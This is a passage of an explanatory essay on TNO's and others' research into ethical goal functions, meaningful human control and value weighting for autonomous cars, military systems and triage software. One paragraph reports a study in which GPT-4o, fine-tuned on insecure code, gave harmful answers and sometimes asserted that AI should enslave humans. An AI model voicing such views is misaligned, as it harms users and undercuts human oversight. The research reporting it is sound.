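| Score of the worst-off group | 0 | 0.5 | Road |

The choice of scale can also change the result. If the wheelchair users could give the pavement −1 instead of 0, its average would fall to 0.44 and the road would score higher. The council would then have to decide whether the wheelchair users were exaggerating or whether the original scale had prevented them from expressing how badly the robots affected them.

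No neutral formula can settle this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Numerical scores can avoid Arrow's result, but only on the assumption that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes a separate difficulty, which would arise even if everybody agreed on how to compare people's welfare.

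For small-scale uses, Aliman and Kester would let each user adjust the machine's moral model. Users then don't have to agree on choices that affect only themselves, such as the temperature in a car. But a passenger who gives more weight to speed also puts pedestrians at risk, who can't change the settings. For public uses, Aliman and Kester want the law to constrain the model where feasible. This is probably the most practical answer because legislatures already make binding decisions for people who disagree, although it leaves minorities as dependent on the legislature as they are now.

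### Goals that nobody can take out and replace

All of this assumes that the goal function is a separate part of the machine, which is not true of every learning system. In 2022 Aliman and Kester wrote that suitable systems already existed and gave deep-learning systems as one example. Gros, Kester, Werkhoven and colleagues (2024) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, arguing that the limitations of deep learning prevent people from effectively updating a car's decisions to reflect ethical values.

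Both statements are partly true. Engineers do use explicit goal functions to train neural networks. Gros and colleagues explain that these functions can also help engineers select training data, such as more scenes from school zones, and that explicit criteria help them evaluate the trained car. But the car's behaviour then depends on a very large number of values set during training, and there may be no separate group of values that engineers could change to give more weight to the safety of cyclists.

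Gros and colleagues use GAIA-1, a model from the company Wayve, as a case study. It has over 9 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network), and Wayve trained it for 15 days on 4,700 hours of driving data from London. However, GAIA-1's task is to predict how a driving scene continues, and a component that only predicts does not need to contain ethical goals. The objection is stronger for a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such a network may mix predictions with priorities.

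Research on language models gives more direct evidence that abilities and values can be linked. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

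This means that Aliman and Kester's proposal excludes many of the systems people now use, or requires engineers to rebuild them. It doesn't refute the proposal, which needs only one suitable design. Gros and colleagues recommend hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit models and goal functions. They acknowledge that explicit models handle large amounts of unstructured data inefficiently and that people have to maintain the knowledge in them. A car with hybrid AI would probably still use a neural network to recognise cyclists, and giving their safety a high weight would not protect a cyclist the network mistook for a road sign.

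The behaviour specifications that AI companies publish are a partial alternative. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models state in ordinary language how the models should behave, and both companies have revised these documents. Revising them resembles part of the feedback loop, and publishing them meets Aliman and Kester's recommendation that ethical goal functions should be public. But the companies write the documents themselves and rely largely on training to make the models follow them. Anyone can read and criticise the text, but checking what a model has learned from it requires testing the model. Operators can also change some of a language model's goals through written instructions, without retraining it, though its training affects how reliably it follows them.

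Even a replaceable goal component may not enforce the limits a legislature wants. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a limit the system will break for enough reward is only a heavily weighted preference. The legislature would therefore need hard limits that the robot applies before it compares scores. The robot would still have to recognise a school street correctly.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

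The same paper rejects the "responsibility gap", in which neither the programmer nor the user can bear full responsibility for what an unpredictable machine does. It argues that AI systems of this kind concentrate human responsibility. Disentanglement could help show where that responsibility lies, so it is relevant to both of Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control.

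An ethical goal function helps with the first condition, tracking, because it makes some of people's moral reasons explicit, and the feedback loop is meant to keep the function up to date. But a robot can follow its function perfectly and still fail to track people's reasons. If a street becomes a play area in June and the council doesn't update the function until January, the robot will until then treat the children there as it would on an ordinary street.

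The second condition, tracing, requires a person in the chain who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Suppose a robot enters a bicycle lane and injures someone. If investigators find from its records that it predicted the risk correctly but gave more weight to a quick delivery, they should look at the people who chose the weights. If it estimated a risk of one in a million when the real risk was one in a thousand, they should look first at the manufacturer. These cases would be much harder to tell apart if the system did not keep its predictions separate from its values.

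Some errors are clearly neither the council's nor the manufacturer's, because a goal function covers only the features that somebody chose to include. Aliman and Kester refer to finding a meaningful level of description as the "moral chunking problem". If a car cuts through a funeral procession that its model cannot represent, the council could blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could reply that it was never asked to include such processions. To avoid this, the law would have to make somebody responsible for the list of features as well as for the weights.

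## Where TNO used the ideas

TNO has applied goal functions mainly to warships, weapons and cars. Some relevant projects came before the 2018 paper, which cites them, and some build on its proposal. Others use terms such as "self-awareness" and "meaningful human control" but have no clear connection to the paper, so their results are weak evidence for or against its proposal.

### Earlier and parallel projects

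Two projects in the paper's reference list concern machines that support human decisions. One involves ships with dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the thrusters to hold the ship in place. The operator has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has to understand the situation quickly. The other is Urban Strategy, TNO's computer model of cities, which estimates how a plan such as a new road would affect traffic, noise and air quality. A goal function could score these predictions. TNO's partnership with the University of Amsterdam was meant to apply computer models to other areas, including crime, public health and the energy transition.

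The clearest demonstration of a goal function directing equipment comes from the Dutch navy's plans for ships with smaller crews. *Autonomous Planning for Surface Engagement using a Multi-Agent System* (de Gier, Nijsten and colleagues, 2020) describes software that plans a ship's course and its use of sensors and weapons. The commanding officer's goals form a weighted function, and the crew makes the final decision.

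In one simulation, the ship escorts a vessel such as an oil tanker through a strait and disables three attacking boats. When the main gun is out of action, the ship uses a shorter-range weapon, and the attackers almost get close enough to fire on the tanker. When the goal changes from protecting the tanker to preserving the ship itself, it engages two boats and then withdraws, leaving the third chasing the tanker.

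De Gier and colleagues report that the system performed well in front of current and former naval personnel, but they give no figures. They found that adding separate scores greatly limits what the function can express. For example, an enemy's capabilities are related to the risk it poses, so a simple sum may count the same danger twice. The function contains only military goals, and the researchers draw on Kester and Ditzel's earlier work rather than the 2018 proposal.

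Other TNO projects mostly share the paper's vocabulary. In *Intelligent autonomous vehicles with an extendable knowledge base and meaningful human control* (2019), Beckers, Hillerström and colleagues tested flying and driving robots in a simulation. The robots tracked their own performance and alerted an operator when they might need help. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a prototype for delegating tasks to robots and a laboratory test that measures how much control people have. This work is relevant to building competent and cooperative machines, but it doesn't test whether a society can express its values as a goal function.

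### A division of roles for military operations

In 2019 Elands and colleagues, including Kester, applied the proposal to military operations. They criticised armed forces for often measuring effort, such as the number of sorties flown or munitions dropped, instead of progress towards the mission's goals. They also objected that so many people and programs contribute to a decision that it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result.

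Their framework gives each party a separate job:

| Party | Job |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war |
| Government and military authorities | Set the strategic goals and the rules of engagement |
| Commander | Sets the mission goal function within those limits |
| Manufacturer | Tests the machine against both functions before deployment |
| Courts | Decide who is accountable for unlawful acts |

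Suppose a commander has to get a convoy through a contested area. The machine proposes a course of action and explains it, and the commander approves or vetoes it. The commander can also ask about the consequences of the goal function in hypothetical scenarios. During the mission, the machine estimates how well it is achieving the goals. The commander or an operator can abort if the machine performs far below expectations or acts against its goal function. The machine must never change its goal function.

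If no ethical goal function is available, the framework allows a commander under time pressure to write the ethical and legal part, and the legislature can evaluate those choices. This exception could easily become the rule, because no legislature is known to have adopted such a function. For now, the commander would be doing a job that the framework is meant to take away from commanders.

### The duty to justify an intervention

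Under the framework, a person who overrides the machine's plans or actions is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify doing so to the judicial authorities. This makes sense for a commander who wants to accept more civilian deaths than the goal function allows, but it also applies to one who wants to use less force.

Suppose the machine identifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher, but the commander thinks it might be a bus. If the commander vetoes the attack and the vehicle was a launcher, people may die and the commander has to explain the veto. If the commander approves the attack and the vehicle was a bus, the manufacturer may share the blame. Approval is therefore often safer for the commander, and the duty to explain vetoes probably discourages some interventions that ought to happen. Requiring reasons for approvals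 as well would reduce the imbalance. Legislators could also judge interventions that reduce the use of force more leniently, although holding fire can get people killed too.

A TNO experiment suggests that people defer to machines even without such a duty. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues asked seven healthcare professionals to assign simulated patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home treatment during a pandemic. In November 2020, the participants worked first alone and then with software in three roles, with 16 patients in each round.

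When the software only gave advice, many participants changed their decision if the advice differed from it. They thought the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had actually based the advice on the answers of ten non-experts.

In the next round, the software left the morally difficult cases to the participant and handled the rest. Participants valued being able to overrule this division, but five of the seven found it hard to keep an overview. In the last round, the software made every decision and participants could not overrule it. All seven were uncomfortable with this and did not feel responsible for the software's decisions.

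The study was small and exploratory, and all participants saw the three designs in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. The military framework relies on the machine explaining its plans, but participants in the study made little use of the explanations when under time pressure, and a commander under attack might have even less time to read them.

### Instructions beforehand, an account afterwards

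Werkhoven (2022), in *Towards Digital Life*, a vision paper for TNO's 90th anniversary, recommends something close to the last of these designs for situations in which people can't intervene, such as a cyberattack that moves too fast or an underwater rescue robot that loses contact with its operator. Werkhoven wants a "human before the loop" here, meaning that people give the machine a legitimate moral code in advance and the machine has to explain and account for its actions afterwards. When people have time to understand and correct a machine, Werkhoven wants them to stay "in the loop".

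The legislature again determines the values, and the executive sets the operational goals. Producers make machines technically able to use a moral model, TNO's later term for a machine-readable specification of values, but do not choose those values.

That boundary is hard to maintain in practice, as the triage software shows. The software gave patients a basic score of 1, 2 or 3 for mild, average or severe symptoms, and intensive care required at least 2.5. Participants could give priority to patients by age, profession, gender or family situation, and each such choice raised or lowered a patient's score by 0.25. If a participant gave priority to people under 60, medical staff and parents, a severely ill 70-year-old teacher without children would score 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and go to the ward, while a 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms would score 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and go to intensive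 care. Both decisions would have been reversed if the researchers had used 0.15 instead of 0.25, so picking that number is a moral choice, even if it looks technical.

Werkhoven also expected that, for at least another decade, AI would obey the goals and methods people gave it. The experiment in which GPT-4o gave harmful answers after training on insecure code makes this assumption look unsafe. If a machine doesn't reliably follow its moral model, writing a better one in advance won't be enough.

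### Grunberg's objection

The novelist Arnon Grunberg objected to settling such choices in advance. In a conversation with Werkhoven, which TNO published as *Arnon Grunberg on AI, creativity and morality* (2022), he discussed a self-driving car that must hit either an elderly man or a mother with a child. Grunberg argued that if society agreed that the car may hit the old man, the man would become a second-class citizen. He would go out in public knowing that he would come off worst in an accident, although the rule of law gives everyone the same rights at every age. Grunberg would rather leave the outcome to chance.

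Werkhoven asked whether a society would not make moral progress by thinking such situations through beforehand, instead of leaving them to a panicking driver. It might, but that does not answer Grunberg's point about equal rights. His point is strongest against functions that score people by who they are, and weaker against a function based only on how many people would be hurt and how badly. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made a similar distinction in 2017, when it ruled out choosing between potential victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition.

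### The promised choice experiments

Kester and Werkhoven later helped to build a goal function that does take age into account. Elands and colleagues had acknowledged in 2019 that their claims "remain to be validated" and announced choice experiments for the coming year. In such experiments, people choose between options, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. TNO does not appear to have published a military choice experiment. Researchers elsewhere have studied the military case. For example, *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) is an empirical study of trade-offs between values.

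Kester and Werkhoven's published experiment is about cars. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people on a university campus, most of them students, and excluded two who failed the attention checks. Each participant answered 24 questions about unavoidable dilemmas, choosing either one of two actions by the car or no action. The options differed in six features: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm.

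The resulting goal function has two stages. If only one option avoids serious physical harm, the function selects that option. If both options involve serious harm, or neither does, it adds up weights for the six features, with a different set of weights for each case.

The function correctly predicted an average of 63.8% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. Guessing between the two actions would be right about half the time. Part of the error is unavoidable because people disagree. If participants split 70 to 30 on a question, even the best single prediction is right only 70% of the time.

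The weights are more worrying than the accuracy. When serious harm is unavoidable, a serious injury adds 0.455 to an option's score and a death subtracts 0.697. The score drops by 1.77 if the victim has lived only part of a normal life, but doesn't change if the victim is at the end of life. If the options are otherwise equal, seriously injuring the younger person scores 0.455 − 1.77 = −1.315, while killing the older one scores −0.697. The car would therefore kill the older person rather than seriously injure the younger one, which goes further than the case Grunberg described.

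Gros and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and the age weights are uncertain. The result also depends on the assumption that the effects of different features add together, and participants might well reject the result if asked directly. Any society using this method would need to check for such implications before putting the function in a car. The researchers' longer list of features included a lottery, which is close to what Grunberg wanted, but they left it out of this experiment because earlier participants had found other features more relevant.

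### Moral Models for AI Safety

TNO's research programme Moral Models for AI Safety aims to develop methods that organisations in any field can use. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* gives the example of a car that pulls over illegally to let an ambulance pass. The programme has four steps, which could work as follows in that case:

1. Value identification: researchers ask drivers, ambulance crews and others what matters to them, such as saving lives and obeying traffic law.
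2. Value specification: they translate these values into behaviour, such as crossing a solid line for an ambulance if the space beyond it is clear.
3. Value implementation: engineers build the specification into the car.
4. Value alignment: people keep evaluating the car's behaviour and adjust it when it departs from the relevant moral standard.

The weights from the choice experiment show why the last step matters. A serious breach of the law by the car lowers an option's score by 1.87. Breaking the law so that a victim suffers a serious injury instead of dying therefore scores 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.415, which is worse than the −0.697 for obeying the law and letting the victim die. A car with these weights could fail in the kind of case the ambulance example describes.

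TNO gives no dates for the programme and reports no pilots or results, so its methods are best treated as proposals. The claim that a moral model would let a car calculate the right behaviour "in every imaginable situation" is much stronger than the view of Aliman and Kester, who thought only an approximation was possible.

### Feedback loops for military AI

TNO's later military work is more cautious on this point. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a position paper for an international summit, describes moral models as approximations by definition. It turns the socio-technological feedback loop into a procedure for approving a particular system in a particular context. A team that includes legislators, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations assesses the risk of unintentional harm, defines the relevant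 values, and then decides whether the system needs a moral model. A set of rules may be enough for a predictable system such as Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch naval ships at close range. After testing, the team decides whether the system is fit for use, and it repeats the process throughout the system's life.

The position paper illustrates the approach with a hypothetical attack on a United Nations compound. Dozens of small armed drones approach while refugees walk towards the gate. Using live images from her own drone, the commander shoots down only the attacking drones that are not above the refugees. When the images disappear, she switches to an automatic system that still receives her drone's data. The system is less accurate than a skilled operator, but its designers have programmed it not to attack drones above people.

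This is a plausible case for relying on instructions given beforehand. But Elands and colleagues also say that a human operator must take over if the system's goals and model of the world don't cover the situation. In the scenario, the commander uses the automatic system because she can no longer see where the refugees are. If something unforeseen happened then, she would have to take control without the information she needed. Designers would have to give the system a safe fallback, and it is not obvious what that would be during an attack.

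A year later, Neerincx and Kester co-wrote a fuller version. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes four connected loops for governance, design, development and operation. Problems found in operation can lead to new training, a new design or new rules. Developers are not supposed to decide for themselves how a moral value should affect the system's behaviour, as they did with the 0.25 in the triage software.

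The chapter combines goal functions and work agreements again, but gives both a smaller role than the 2018 paper did. The ethical goal function is now one of 15 methods and functions on a list that also includes training soldiers, restricting where a system may operate and putting a fence around its workplace. Reducing its role seems sensible, since a fence still works when the goal function is wrong. Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the loops with an invented case of rapid-fire guns defending a base against car bombs. They were still adapting the method to realistic use cases when they wrote the chapter, and they report no test of whether it makes a military system behave better.
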